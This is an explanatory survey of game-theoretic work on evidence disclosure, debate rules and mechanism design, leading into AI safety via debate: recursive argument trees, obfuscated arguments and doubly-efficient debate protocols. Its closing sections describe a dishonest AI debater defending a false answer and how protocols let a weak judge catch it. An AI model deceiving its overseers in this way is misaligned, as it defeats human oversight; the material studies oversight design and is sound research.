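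Hagenbach and colleagues work out what skepticism requires by asking which types would like to pass for which others. A type t *wants to masquerade* as type s if t would gain from everyone else believing it was s. A *worst-case type* in a set is one that no other type in the set wants to masquerade as. The workers who can prove their productivity all want to pass for someone more productive, so the worst-case type in any set is the least productive.

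A player has an *evidence base* if each of their types has its own message proving that the player belongs to a set of types in which the sending type is a worst case. For example, a worker worth 20 would need a message proving that she is worth at least 20. When the other players respond to an unexpected message by attributing it to a single type, full disclosure is possible in equilibrium if and only if every player has an evidence base and there is a worst-case type in every set that a player can prove.

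Suppose type 1 wants to pass for type 2, type 2 for type 3, and type 3 for type 1, and all three can stay silent. Whichever type the other players attribute silence to, another type would gain by staying silent, so this kind of skepticism can't deter concealment. Without such cycles, every set of types has a worst-case type, and full disclosure is possible exactly when the evidence bases exist.

The result does not require the players to have opposed interests, so it applies to groups that Lipman and Seppi's rule does not cover. Hagenbach and colleagues apply it to a parliament in which members and expert witnesses hold separate evidence about a proposal, and find conditions under which everyone would reveal their evidence before the vote. But the players need to understand one another's incentives well enough to identify the worst case, and Lipman and Seppi's receiver does not need that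 knowledge. There may also be other equilibria in which some players conceal what they know, whereas "believe unless refuted" leads to the truth in every equilibrium.

### When each side can reveal everything

Opposed interests and full provability are a strong combination. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) models senders who commission studies at the same time, before anyone knows the state. Each sender could commission a study that fully reveals the state. The receiver sees each study's design and findings, and the senders' payoffs always sum to zero.

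In their example, an environmental and a corporate lobbyist commission reports for a politician who will vote on a climate bill. The politician thinks there is a 60% chance that climate change is a serious threat and supports the bill whenever that chance is at least 50%. If neither lobbyist commissions anything informative, the bill passes. The corporate lobbyist would do better to reveal the truth, because the bill would then pass only 60% of the time. Either lobbyist can always reveal the truth, so the bill passes 60% of the time in every equilibrium.

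This leaves open whether partly informative reports could also produce exactly 60%. Ravindran and Cui prove that they cannot in equilibrium, because one lobbyist could always gain by commissioning a different report. With two possible states, the receiver learns the truth in every equilibrium as long as at least one sender cares what the receiver learns.

With more states, the condition is that payoffs must not change linearly as the receiver's belief shifts between any two of them. If they did, nobody would gain on average by distinguishing those two states, and the senders might leave them unresolved. When the receiver has a limited number of actions, they almost always learn enough to choose the best one.

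In this model, either sender could reveal the truth alone, which Lipman and Seppi's senders cannot do. The senders also commit to a study before knowing what it will show and cannot hide the findings afterwards, whereas Lipman and Seppi's senders know the state from the start and choose what to show. Ravindran and Cui find that their result no longer holds if only a very limited range of studies is available, and that zero-sum competition can then even leave the receiver with less information.

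### Paying someone to correct the mistake

Developers can make AI debaters' interests conflict by choosing their rewards. Economists have a similar tool in *implementation theory*, where a planner commits to rules meant to produce the right outcome in every equilibrium. Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, list three restrictions in Lipman and Seppi's analysis: all senders have the same evidence, their preferences conflict, and for the most part each speaks once, in sequence. Ben-Porath and Lipman remove all three and allow the planner to fine or reward the parties.

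A condition called *measurability* allows the right outcome to differ between two states only if some party's evidence differs between them. This condition is necessary when the parties want the same things in every state. If the planner can move large enough sums between the parties, it is also sufficient with two or more parties, whatever their preferences. The payments serve only as threats, since none is made in equilibrium.

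The half-proofs Q and R show what money adds. Suppose two parties know the state and both hold whatever evidence exists. The planner asks one of them to report the state and lets the other object:

- If the report is Y and the other party objects that the state is really X, the reporter must show R, which exists in Y but not in X. If the objection is that the state is Z, the reporter must show Q.
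- If the report is X or Z, an objector must refute it with evidence.

Whoever loses such a dispute pays the other a large sum. The other party can now profit by objecting to a false report but not to a true one, so the reporter tells the truth. The planner does not need to know what either party wants. "Believe unless refuted" failed on this evidence because whoever claimed Y had to answer both possible doubts in advance. Here they have to answer only the doubt that the opponent raises.

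Ben-Porath and Lipman also have a result for arbitrarily small payments when at least three parties all act at once. It relies on an integer game, in which parties who disagree compete by naming numbers. It is hard to imagine a court using one. Their results still hold if parties can forge evidence, as long as forging it costs something, however little.

Kartik and Tercieux (2008), in *Implementation with Evidence*, use a still broader notion of evidence, in which showing something false may be impossible or just more costly than showing something true. Their necessary condition, *evidence-monotonicity*, pairs the right outcome in each state with evidence that the parties can provide there at no cost. If that outcome would be wrong in another state, the change of state must give at least one party a new reason to depart from the pair, because either its preferences or its evidence has changed.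 The condition is also sufficient with three or more parties if no outcome is ever the favourite of all the parties or of all but one.

A small preference for honesty can replace documents entirely. Kartik and Tercieux show that, under the same conditions, the planner can achieve any goal if at least one party is even slightly averse to misreporting the state. Lipman and Seppi assume no such preference, so their senders lie whenever lying benefits them.

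Kartik and Tercieux find two further requirements when the parties want the same things in every state and cannot produce false evidence. The planner must have some ability to reward parties for providing evidence. The evidence may also have to separate a state from a whole set of others at once, because everyone in their setting acts simultaneously.

Suppose several parties know the state, but only one has evidence, again Q and R, and it can show only one item. In state Y, that party has to show something in equilibrium. If it shows Q, everyone could behave the same way in state X. The party has fewer alternatives in X than in Y, so if it had no reason to behave differently in Y, it has none in X. The planner then gets the outcome meant for Y in both states. Showing R causes the same problem with Z. No single item separates Y from both X and Z, because Q is also available in X and R is also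 available in Z.

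## Limits on how much may be shown, and the value of speaking in turn

The party with Q and R fails in that last example because it must pick one item before it knows which doubt it has to answer. Bull and Watson add a second player to the same evidence structure and show that letting the party hear a claim first can solve the problem.

### Choosing evidence after hearing a claim

Both players know whether the state is X, Y or Z. Player 1 has no evidence. Player 2 must show exactly one item, which is Q in X, R in Z, and either Q or R in Y. The designer wants player 2 to pay player 1 $1 in X and Z, and nothing in Y.

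This would be easy if player 2 could show both items. The designer could waive the payment whenever player 2 showed Q and R, which is possible only in Y. When player 2 can show only one item, the order of events matters.

Consider first a procedure in which both players act at once. By the weak revelation result, the designer can ask both players to report the state truthfully while player 2 also shows an item. In state Y, that item is either Q or R. If it is Q, the designer has to decide what happens when player 1 reports X while player 2 reports Y and shows Q. This can come about in two ways:

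- The state is Y, and player 1 is lying to get paid. To deter this lie, the designer must order no payment.
- The state is X, and player 2 is lying to avoid paying. To deter this lie, the designer must order the payment.

The designer sees the same reports and the same item in both cases, so no rule can deter both lies. If player 2 shows R in state Y instead, the same conflict arises when player 1 reports Z. Therefore, no static mechanism can achieve the goal.

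Now player 1 names the state publicly before player 2 chooses an item. Player 2 pays nothing if player 1 said Y, or if the item proves that player 1 lied (R after "X", or Q after "Z"). Otherwise player 2 pays $1. In state Y, player 2 can expose either lie, so player 1 gets nothing whatever it says. In state X, player 2 has only Q, which is consistent with "X", so player 1 tells the truth and gets the dollar. The same reasoning applies in Z. Every equilibrium leads to the right payment, because one player's gain is the other's loss.

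Player 1 loses money by saying Y, so the designer can accept that claim without evidence, as long as the designer knows which player wants the payment. Under "believe unless refuted", someone would have to prove Y.

In ordinary mechanism design, timing makes no such difference to what a designer can achieve in equilibrium, because a player who wants to react to what others say can submit a full plan of replies at the start. Player 2 could submit a plan too, such as "R if player 1 says X, and Q if player 1 says Z", but it could submit the same plan in state X, where it doesn't have R, so the plan doesn't prove that it has R. Similarly, the defence lawyer in the damages case had to hear a number before choosing which number to rule out.

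### Claims first, then evidence

Bull and Watson prove that, under normality, if a dynamic mechanism achieves a goal, some static mechanism achieves it too. In the static mechanism, the designer collects a report and maximal evidence from every player, then simulates the dynamic mechanism, making each player's moves as a player of the reported type would have made them.

As in the strong revelation result, a player who can show another type's maximal evidence could have imitated that type throughout the original procedure. If a player's evidence does not match the report, the designer plays out some strategy that the player could have followed in the original procedure using that evidence. The new procedure therefore creates no new ways to gain by lying. The argument fails with Q and R, because showing Q in state Y doesn't establish that player 2 could have shown R if necessary.

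Without normality, a designer may need a dynamic mechanism, but a simple kind always suffices. Bull and Watson's second theorem covers all procedures in which each player presents evidence once, in any order and with any amount of talk before and after. Whatever such a procedure achieves, the designer can also achieve in three stages:

1. Each player privately reports its type to the designer.
2. The designer sends each player a private message.
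3. All players show their evidence at the same time.

In the proof, the designer again simulates the original procedure, using the reports and drawing any chance events at random. For each player, the designer finds the point at which that player would have had to show evidence. The private message contains only what the player would have known at that point.

If everyone then shows what their reports imply, the designer carries out the outcome computed from those reports. Otherwise, the designer finds the player who would have departed from the plan first and works out what would have happened if that player had shown the unexpected item and the others had followed the plan. Any lie or unexpected item therefore has the same result as a strategy the player could have used in the original procedure, where it would not have benefited them.

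So players never need to see one another's evidence before choosing their own, although the claims have to come first. When all players know the state, the designer can skip the private messages and make the claims public. Bull and Watson compare the three stages to a trial, in which the parties make opening statements and then present evidence.

Conversation can also help when there is only one sender, but for a different reason. *Persuasion and dynamic communication* (Sher, 2014) studies a sender who always wants the receiver to say yes and a receiver who wants to say yes only in some states. Conversation helps this receiver only if the receiver's questions are unpredictable, because a sender who knows which question will follow a claim could just as well answer it at the start.

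A short job interview shows how unpredictable questions help. An employer wants to hire candidates who have two of three skills and reject those who have only one, but each candidate has time to demonstrate only one skill. The six kinds of candidate are equally common. If candidates choose which skill to demonstrate, the employer misjudges at least two of the six kinds. For instance, if the employer hires anyone who demonstrates either of two particular skills, everyone with two skills gets the job, but so do two of the three kinds with only one.

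The employer can instead ask each candidate to name two skills, then test one of them at random. Everyone with two skills passes, and those with one skill pass half the time, so the employer averages 1.5 mistakes across the six kinds of candidate.

Random questions are unnecessary under a condition Sher calls *foresight*. In each state where the receiver wants to say yes, the sender must have one item that is hardest to fake. If that item is also available in a state where the receiver wants to say no, then so are all the other items the sender has in the yes state. Foresight is weaker than normality because it only concerns separating the yes states from the no states. With Q and R, foresight holds if the receiver wants to say yes in X and Y, since Q never exists in Z, but it fails if the receiver wants to say yes only in Y.

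### A listener with time for two arguments

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) look for the debate rules that make the best use of limited time. Two speakers argue before a listener, who must choose between two options and wants the one that most of five facts favour. Each fact is equally likely to favour either option, independently of the others, so there are 32 equally likely states. Both speakers know all five facts, but speaker 1 always wants the first option and speaker 2 the second.

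A speaker can only prove facts that favour their own side, and cannot lie, concede a point or make an unsupported claim. The listener has time for only two facts, so some mistakes are unavoidable. With time for three, it could avoid them by asking speaker 1 to prove three favourable facts and choosing the first option if speaker 1 succeeded. Glazer and Rubinstein count the states in which the listener chooses wrongly under each of three formats.

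In the first format, only speaker 1 speaks, proving two facts. If any two facts were enough, speaker 1 would wrongly win in the ten states where exactly two facts are favourable. The best rule divides the facts into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and requires both of speaker 1's facts to come from the same group. A speaker with three favourable facts always has two in one group, so speaker 1 never loses wrongly. The rule makes four mistakes, letting speaker 1 win wrongly when the only favourable facts are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5.

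In the second format, the two speakers each prove one fact simultaneously, and Glazer and Rubinstein report five mistakes. Their rule arranges the facts in a circle, and speaker 2 wins only by proving a neighbour of the fact that speaker 1 proves. If facts 1 and 2 favour speaker 1 and the rest favour speaker 2, speaker 2 should win. But speaker 2 needs fact 5 against fact 1 and fact 3 against fact 2, and has to guess which fact speaker 1 will prove, so each speaker wins half the time. The speakers have to guess like this in ten states, which adds up to five mistakes on average.

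In the third format, speaker 1 proves a fact and speaker 2 replies with another. The number of mistakes falls to three under this rule:

| Speaker 1 opens with | Speaker 2 wins by replying with |
|---|---|
| fact 1 | fact 2 |
| fact 2 | fact 3 or fact 5 |
| fact 3 | fact 4 |
| fact 4 | fact 2 or fact 5 |
| fact 5 | fact 1 or fact 4 |

An opening argument wins if every reply that could defeat it is a fact that favours speaker 1, because speaker 2 then cannot prove any of those replies. Opening with fact 1 therefore amounts to claiming that facts 1 and 2 are favourable, and opening with fact 2 amounts to claiming that 2, 3 and 5 are. Speaker 1 proves only the opening fact, and speaker 2 can try to refute the rest of the claim. Speaker 1 wrongly wins when only facts 1 and 2 are favourable, or only 3 and 4, and wrongly loses when the favourable facts are 1, 3 and 5.

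No sequential rule can make fewer than three mistakes, because speaker 1 has only five possible openings. Exactly three facts favour speaker 1 in ten of the states. An opening that amounts to claiming three facts wins in only one of those ten. An opening that amounts to claiming two facts wins in three of them, but it also wins wrongly when only those two facts are favourable. If two openings are two-fact claims and three are three-fact claims, speaker 1 wins in at most nine of the ten states, so there are at least three mistakes, one wrongful loss and two wrongful wins. Using fewer two-fact claims leaves at least three states in which speaker 1 wrongly loses, and using more produces at least three wrongful wins.

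This is also why the strength of a reply has to depend on the argument it answers. If the same replies won against every opening argument, all the openings would test the same facts, and the listener would make at least ten mistakes.

### What a reply gives away

The best rule can look unfair if you only count proofs. If speaker 1 proves fact 1, speaker 2 wins by replying with fact 2 but loses by replying with fact 3, although either reply leaves each speaker with one proven fact. Glazer and Rubinstein explain the difference by what the listener can infer. In the equilibrium they describe, speaker 2 gives a winning reply if one is available, so a reply with fact 3 shows that fact 2 favours speaker 1. Speaker 1 then has two facts to speaker 2's one, with two unknown, and a 75% chance of having the majority. After a reply with fact 2, that chance is 20%.

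The listener therefore has no reason to abandon the rule after hearing the arguments. But the same game has other equilibria. One, which Glazer and Rubinstein call particularly natural, produces seven mistakes. In it, speaker 1 proves the first fact that favours speaker 1, speaker 2 proves the next fact after it that favours speaker 2, and the listener draws conclusions from the facts the speakers skipped.

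The best rule also violates the intuitive principle that which of two arguments wins should not depend on which is made first. Under the rule in the table, speaker 1 wins by opening with fact 1 when speaker 2 replies with fact 3, and also by opening with fact 3 when speaker 2 replies with fact 1. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model treats at least one pair of arguments this way.

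Students at Tel Aviv University answered short questions designed to test whether people judge replies in a similar way. In one, an opponent has proved that education has got worse in Bangkok, and the student can reply with proof that it has improved in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half of 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. In a question about which television channel was better, 69% of 58 students thought a report about Tuesday was better answered by a report about Wednesday than by one about Thursday.

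A reply about a distant city may suggest that the speaker had nothing good to report from a nearby one. But the surveys were small and measured which reply students would choose, not what listeners inferred from it. Glazer and Rubinstein call for more experiments.

Real listeners are also unlikely to use a rule as arbitrary as the one in the table. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein consider rules that people could state in everyday terms. If the five facts concern people standing in a row, and a rule can only distinguish neighbours from others, the best sequential rule requires speaker 2 to answer with a neighbour and makes five mistakes. If a rule can only refer to who ranks above whom, the minimum is ten mistakes.

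Speaking in turn can then lose its advantage. With the five cities, a rule that can only distinguish the Far East from elsewhere makes at least seven mistakes in a sequential debate, while requiring a single speaker to prove two facts from the same region leads to only four.

All of these mistakes would disappear if speakers could make claims without proving them. Speaker 1 could list three facts as favourable, and speaker 2 would win only by proving that one of them was not. This takes two moves and at most one proof. Glazer and Rubinstein mention this possibility but exclude it from their main analysis, which concerns how speakers answer one proven argument with another.

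Letting speaker 1 concede a fact would also be enough, even if unsupported claims were not allowed. Speaker 1 could then open in ten ways, with one of five arguments or one of five concessions. The listener could match each opening to one of the ten states in which exactly three facts favour speaker 1.

### Letting the sender choose what to check

*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) reports an experiment on how people behave when they can make any claim but only part of it gets checked. The experiment builds on two later models by Glazer and Rubinstein, which have one sender and no opponent. The sender sees two cards, each with a number from 1 to 9, and tells the receiver what they are, truthfully or not. A hand is good if the cards add up to at least 11. The receiver earns a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one, and the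 sender earns a point whenever the receiver accepts.

Burdea and colleagues compared three versions. In the first, the receiver sees neither card. In the second, the receiver hears the claim and chooses one card to look at. In the third, the sender chooses which card to show. They also ran each version with a threshold of 9, which makes most hands good. In all, 540 people took part at the University of Nottingham. Each kept the same role for 30 rounds, with a new random partner each time, and earned £0.50 a point.

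In theory, talk alone should not affect the receiver's decision, since every sender wants the receiver to accept. With one card visible, there are many equilibria, but the best one for the receiver leads to the same decisions whether the sender or the receiver chooses the card. When the threshold is 11, the receiver accepts exactly those hands that contain a 7 or higher. Who chooses the card matters more in the worst equilibria, where the receiver might gain nothing from seeing it unless the receiver chose it.

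The table compares the receivers' average points per round with two benchmarks, the receiver's best equilibrium and the most that receivers could have earned given how the senders actually behaved.

| Threshold and version | Observed | Best equilibrium | Best response to actual senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, no card visible | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 11, receiver chooses | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 11, sender chooses | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
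| 9, no card visible | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 9, receiver chooses | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 9, sender chooses | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Seeing a card helped receivers significantly in every comparison. Who chose the card made no significant difference to receivers' earnings, as the theory predicts for the best equilibrium. But receivers earned significantly less than in that equilibrium when the sender chose the card, though not when they chose it themselves.

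Without evidence, senders were more honest than the theory predicts, and some admitted to bad hands. Receivers could have used this to earn 0.63 with the threshold of 11, but they earned slightly less than the 0.56 they would have got by rejecting everyone.

The possibility of a check did little to make senders honest. With the threshold of 11, senders reported bad hands truthfully 12% of the time when no card was visible, 19% when the receiver chose and 20% when the sender chose. Receivers gained mainly from what they saw on the card.

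Earnings were similar whether the sender or the receiver chose which card to show, but behaviour was quite different. With the threshold of 11, senders who claimed a good hand and could choose the card showed their higher one 96% of the time. Receivers who could choose checked the card with the higher claim only 65% of the time, more like an auditor making spot checks. They usually accepted if the card matched the claim, even if it was low. When the sender chose, the visible card almost always matched the claim, so receivers paid more attention to how high it was.

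Receivers made different mistakes depending on who chose the card. They accepted 68% of bad hands containing a 7 or higher when the sender chose, but only 44% when they chose it themselves. When receivers chose, they also accepted more of the good hands without a high card (69% compared with 43%), but more of the bad ones too (23% compared with 14%). These gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

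Burdea and colleagues found that simple rules would have earned receivers more than 99% of the best possible payoff in both versions with the threshold of 11. When the sender chooses the card, the receiver accepts only if the sender claims a good hand and shows a 7 or higher. When the receiver chooses, it checks the card with the higher claim and accepts only if the sender claims a good hand and the card matches the claim and is at least a 7. Burdea and colleagues caution that control over the check may matter more when claims and evidence are more complex than two numbered cards.

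## Argument trees and locally checkable steps in AI debate

An AI debate may depend on thousands of facts and inferences instead of two numbered cards, and the judge may still have time to check only one. Recursive debate is a procedure for finding the right one to check. It uses an *argument tree*, in which a claim divides into subclaims, which keep dividing until they reach *leaves*, claims small enough for the judge to check directly.

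Papers on debate usually call the debater who gives the answer Alice and the debater who disputes it Bob. In the basic procedure, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it in their paper on prover-estimator debate, each round has three steps:

1. Alice divides her current claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Her answers must together support the claim.
2. Bob picks one subclaim whose answer he disputes.
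3. That subclaim becomes the current claim for the next round.

When the current claim is a leaf, the judge rules on it. Alice wins the whole debate if her answer to the leaf is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Bob gives up any objection to the other subclaims when he picks one. Irving and colleagues treat switching to another line of argument as admitting defeat. Otherwise Bob could raise one objection after another, and the debate might have to cover the entire tree.

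### Halving a computation

Suppose an AI system has worked out how much a company can deduct from its taxable income. It went through 1,024 invoices in order, decided whether each was a business expense, and added the amount to a running total if it was. Each invoice is one step of the computation. The judge can check any step by reading the invoice, but doesn't have time to check them all.

Alice says that the final total is $90,000. The correct total is $80,000, so Bob disputes her answer. Alice must now state the total after the first 512 invoices, which splits her claim in two. The first part is that the first 512 invoices brought the total from zero to her new figure, and the second is that the last 512 brought it from that figure to $90,000.

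Suppose the correct total after 512 invoices is $41,000. If Alice gives that figure, she is claiming that the last 512 invoices added $49,000, when they added $39,000. If she says $51,000, the second half of her claim is true but the first half is false. Any other figure makes both halves false, so Bob always has a false half to pick.

If Alice says $41,000, Bob picks the second half, and she has to state the total after 768 invoices. Each round halves the number of invoices in dispute, so after ten rounds only one is left. Alice might then be claiming that invoice 700 raised the total from $55,000 to $65,000. The judge reads the invoice, sees that it is for a $10,000 family holiday, and rules for Bob.

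If Alice had given the correct totals throughout, both halves would have been true in every round, and she would have won whichever halves Bob picked. But she needs to know the intermediate totals as well as the final answer. If she had claimed the correct final total of $80,000 but given $45,000 as the midpoint total, both halves would have been false, and Bob could have won.

Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round, so about a million steps would take twenty rounds. Irving and colleagues point out that debate can therefore handle arguments that seem irreducibly long because each step builds on the last. A debater can state the conclusion of the first half, and the debate can then continue on whichever half is disputed.

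The whole tree is still the reason for the answer, but Irving and colleagues argue that a single path is evidence about the whole tree if strong opponents choose it. They compare this to an amateur who watches two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can see who won, and the winner is probably the better player. A path that a weak opponent chooses is much weaker evidence. If Bob had picked the first 512 invoices, the judge would have found a correct step and accepted Alice's false total.

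### What "decomposable" has to mean

Li and colleagues give a formal definition of such a tree. Write L(x) for the correct answer to a yes-or-no question x, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Slightly simplified, the definition is:

> A **recursive decomposition** of width q and depth d is a tree in which each claim above the leaves has q subclaims, and the leaves are d levels below the original claim. A combining rule M computes the correct answer to a claim from the correct answers to its subclaims. If x has subclaims y = (y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>q</sub>) and L(x) is the correct answer to x, then L(x) = M(x, y, L(y<sub>1</sub>), …, L(y<sub>q</sub>)). The judge settles each leaf by answering one question.

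The whole tree, with width q and depth d, has q<sup>d</sup> leaves. The invoice example has width 2 and depth 10, which gives 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 leaves. Its combining rule is "and", so the claim is true if both halves are true. Other trees can use other rules, such as a majority vote. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers on the subject are sound and support it, so each paper is a subclaim.

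Everyone agrees on the combining rule before the debate starts, but Alice builds the tree during the debate and only has to build the parts that Bob asks about. The rule can exclude divisions that are hard to verify, even if they are valid. Alice loses immediately if she proposes an excluded division, so she has a reason to divide her claims in ways the judge can follow.

Having a decomposition in this sense is not much of an achievement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that if a computation of T steps can check the proof of an answer, then halving the record of that computation log<sub>2</sub> T times always produces one. When people call a problem decomposable, they often have more in mind, and it helps to separate four requirements:

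- The subclaims really imply the claim.
- The judge can settle each leaf on its own.
- A false claim always has a false subclaim.
- The honest debater can tell which subclaim is false.

The implication fails if the subclaims leave a gap. If Alice's two subclaims covered invoices 1 to 511 and 513 to 1,024, both could be true while the total was wrong. The judge can spot the missing invoice from the numbering, but gaps are harder to see in an argument made in words. One remedy is to list the implication as a subclaim, so that Bob can dispute it too.

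Irving and colleagues have a related worry about conclusions that rest on many lines of evidence. Alice can summarise the evidence and let Bob challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the lines of evidence combine by a simple operation such as addition, as the invoices do, but it is not clear that it works in general. Even to average a large data set, Alice must compute averages for smaller and smaller subsets and describe those subsets in a way the judge understands.

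*Local checkability* is the requirement that the judge can settle each leaf on its own. It holds for invoice 700 if the invoice shows what the money was for. Suppose instead that invoice 700 is a hotel bill, and only invoice 655, for a conference fee, shows that the trip was for work. A judge who reads only invoice 700 might then get the step wrong.

A judge can sometimes check a single step of an argument without understanding much about its subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, which the debate narrows to whether three statements about "free functors" and related objects imply a fourth. A judge who has never heard of these objects can still see that the fourth statement follows from the other three. They also consider a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory, debate remains just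 as powerful with such a judge, but they suspect that real people would find this way of judging unnatural and might make more mistakes.

Li and colleagues give a short proof that a false claim has at least one false subclaim. Alice's answers for the subclaims must combine to give her answer for the claim. If they were all correct, the combining rule would give the correct answer for the claim too. So if her answer for the claim is wrong, at least one of her answers for the subclaims is also wrong. Repeating the argument at each level gives a chain of wrong answers from the original claim down to a leaf.

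However, there may be only one such chain. If invoice 700 is Alice's only mistake and Bob picks halves at random, he will reach it once in every 1,024 debates on average. So Bob has to be able to tell which subclaim is false, and the definition of a recursive decomposition doesn't guarantee that he can.

With the invoices, he can find the false subclaim by repeating the work. Starting from the totals Alice gives, he processes each half himself and checks whether his result matches hers. This takes 1,024 steps in the first round, 512 in the next, and 2,046 in all. But Li and colleagues point out that finding a false subclaim can be far harder than producing the subclaims. In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know there is a flaw, but neither can find it.

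Alice needs her own knowledge because she has to answer any subclaim Bob might pursue. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore add a condition they call provability, which requires that a single strategy available to Alice correctly answer the original question and every question in the decomposition.

### Debate with unlimited computation

Irving and colleagues' best-known theoretical result avoids these difficulties by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It uses complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

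Without any help, such a judge can decide the problems in the class P. If Alice can offer one statement in support of a yes, the judge can decide the larger class NP, which contains the problems where a yes has a proof that is quick to check. If Bob can then reply, the right answer is yes when Alice has a statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob says. With further turns, the answer to a question x is yes when

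∃s<sub>1</sub> ∀s<sub>2</sub> ∃s<sub>3</sub> … H(x, s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>, s<sub>3</sub>, …) = 1.

Alice can make an opening statement s<sub>1</sub> such that, for every reply s<sub>2</sub> by Bob, she can make a further statement s<sub>3</sub>, and so on, with the judge saying yes at the end.

Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of turns in a debate can grow polynomially with the length of the question, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play leads to the right answer. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of moves is limited.

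The limit is on memory and not on time because each round of halving requires Alice to describe the computation's state at a midpoint. If the memory is small, that description is short, even when the computation runs for an enormous number of steps. A hundred rounds of halving reduce 2<sup>100</sup> steps, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, to a single step.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of counting the prime numbers below 2<sup>n</sup>. Alice states how many primes are in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong. After n rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Before that, the judge only has to add and subtract.

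But the debaters have to know the counts, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps. For n = 200 that is again about 10<sup>30</sup>, too many for any real system. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem shows that a weak judge need not limit what debate can decide, but an honest debater might still be unable to compute the winning strategy.

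### Writing out the whole argument

Alice can write out her whole argument at once, instead of revealing it a little at a time, and let Bob point to a mistake. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little of the debate the judge then has to read. They consider computations by circuits of logic gates, where each gate typically produces one bit from two others.

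For a circuit of 1,024 gates, Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob names a gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads 13 bits: ten to identify the gate, one for its output and two for its inputs. The debate is much longer than with halving, but the judge can ignore nearly all of it.

Alice can also write out the judge's own reasoning, so that the judge checks only one step of that too. The number of bits the judge must read then grows only logarithmically with the question's length, for essentially every problem that a debate of polynomial length can decide. The method reduces only the judge's work, and the analysis still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

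Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, limit the honest debater's computation as well. Their protocols are "doubly efficient" because both the judge and the honest debater can follow them cheaply, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. They first analyse a version of halving, in which Bob can afford to repeat the computation, and then a protocol that gives up recursion:

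1. Alice writes out the result of every step of the computation.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier results that it depends on.
3. The judge reads those results and checks that step.

In the invoice example, Alice writes down 1,024 running totals. All the totals from invoice 700 onwards are $10,000 too high, but only the step at invoice 700 is wrong, because each later total follows correctly from the one before. Bob finds the error by checking that each total equals the previous total plus the current invoice. He doesn't have to guess where the error is, because every step is written out and simple enough to check.

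If the computation takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to at most T log T, which is only slightly more than it takes to solve the problem. The judge needs time proportional to at most l log T, where l is the length of a question put to human judgement. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows.

The halving version takes the debaters about as much work, but the judge has to read the full state of the computation at every midpoint. This is easy for a running total but slow for the memory of a large program. The write-everything protocol avoids this reading by using cross-examination, which lets the judge read only selected parts of the debate and question separate copies of a debater.

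Brown-Cohen and colleagues' motivating example is a language model that drafts contracts, where a single misplaced comma can cost millions. Having lawyers read every draft to train the model would be far too expensive. With doubly-efficient debate, a lawyer would read a small, fixed number of sentences from each contract, however long it was. The protocol also works when Alice must devise a plan and justify it, as long as a person could in principle have checked the whole justification.

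Both debaters also need to predict accurately how people would judge each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may not be able to do this.

### When people disagree about a step

The simple protocols assume that each question has one definite answer, but people may disagree about whether a particular invoice is a business expense. Chance also creates a problem for halving. Irving and colleagues note that if the steps of a simulation involve chance, Alice could choose outcomes that are each plausible but together extremely unlikely.

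The 2024 paper has a second protocol for uncertain judgements. At each step, Alice states the probability that a randomly chosen person would say yes. The debaters then draw the outcome using random numbers from both of them, so neither can choose it alone. Bob can stop the debate at any step where he thinks the probability is wrong, and the judge then asks a sample of people.

For example, Alice might review studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and claim that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in one of them. If Bob objects, Alice wins as long as the share who find one is close enough to 75%.

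This protocol works well only if small errors in these probabilities do not add up to a large error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number K. If no probability is off by more than δ, the probability of the final answer must be off by less than K times δ. An average of many yes-or-no answers meets this condition easily, but a conclusion that depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd or even does not, because changing any one answer changes the conclusion.

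The number of human judgements grows with K<sup>2</sup> but not with T. Even with K = 1, the protocol as written has the judge collect about 20 million judgements on the disputed step, although a tighter analysis might reduce that number. The honest debater then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the outcome more reliable.

### The price of writing everything down

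The main drawback of giving up recursion is that the argument gets longer. In the code review example, the author would have to explain every piece of the program in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance, not just the parts the reviewer questions. Li and colleagues describe the same drawback in terms of the tree. Doubly-efficient debate reduces the number of human judgements to one, but its running time is still proportional to q<sup>d</sup>. A tree of width 10 and depth 10 has ten billion leaves.

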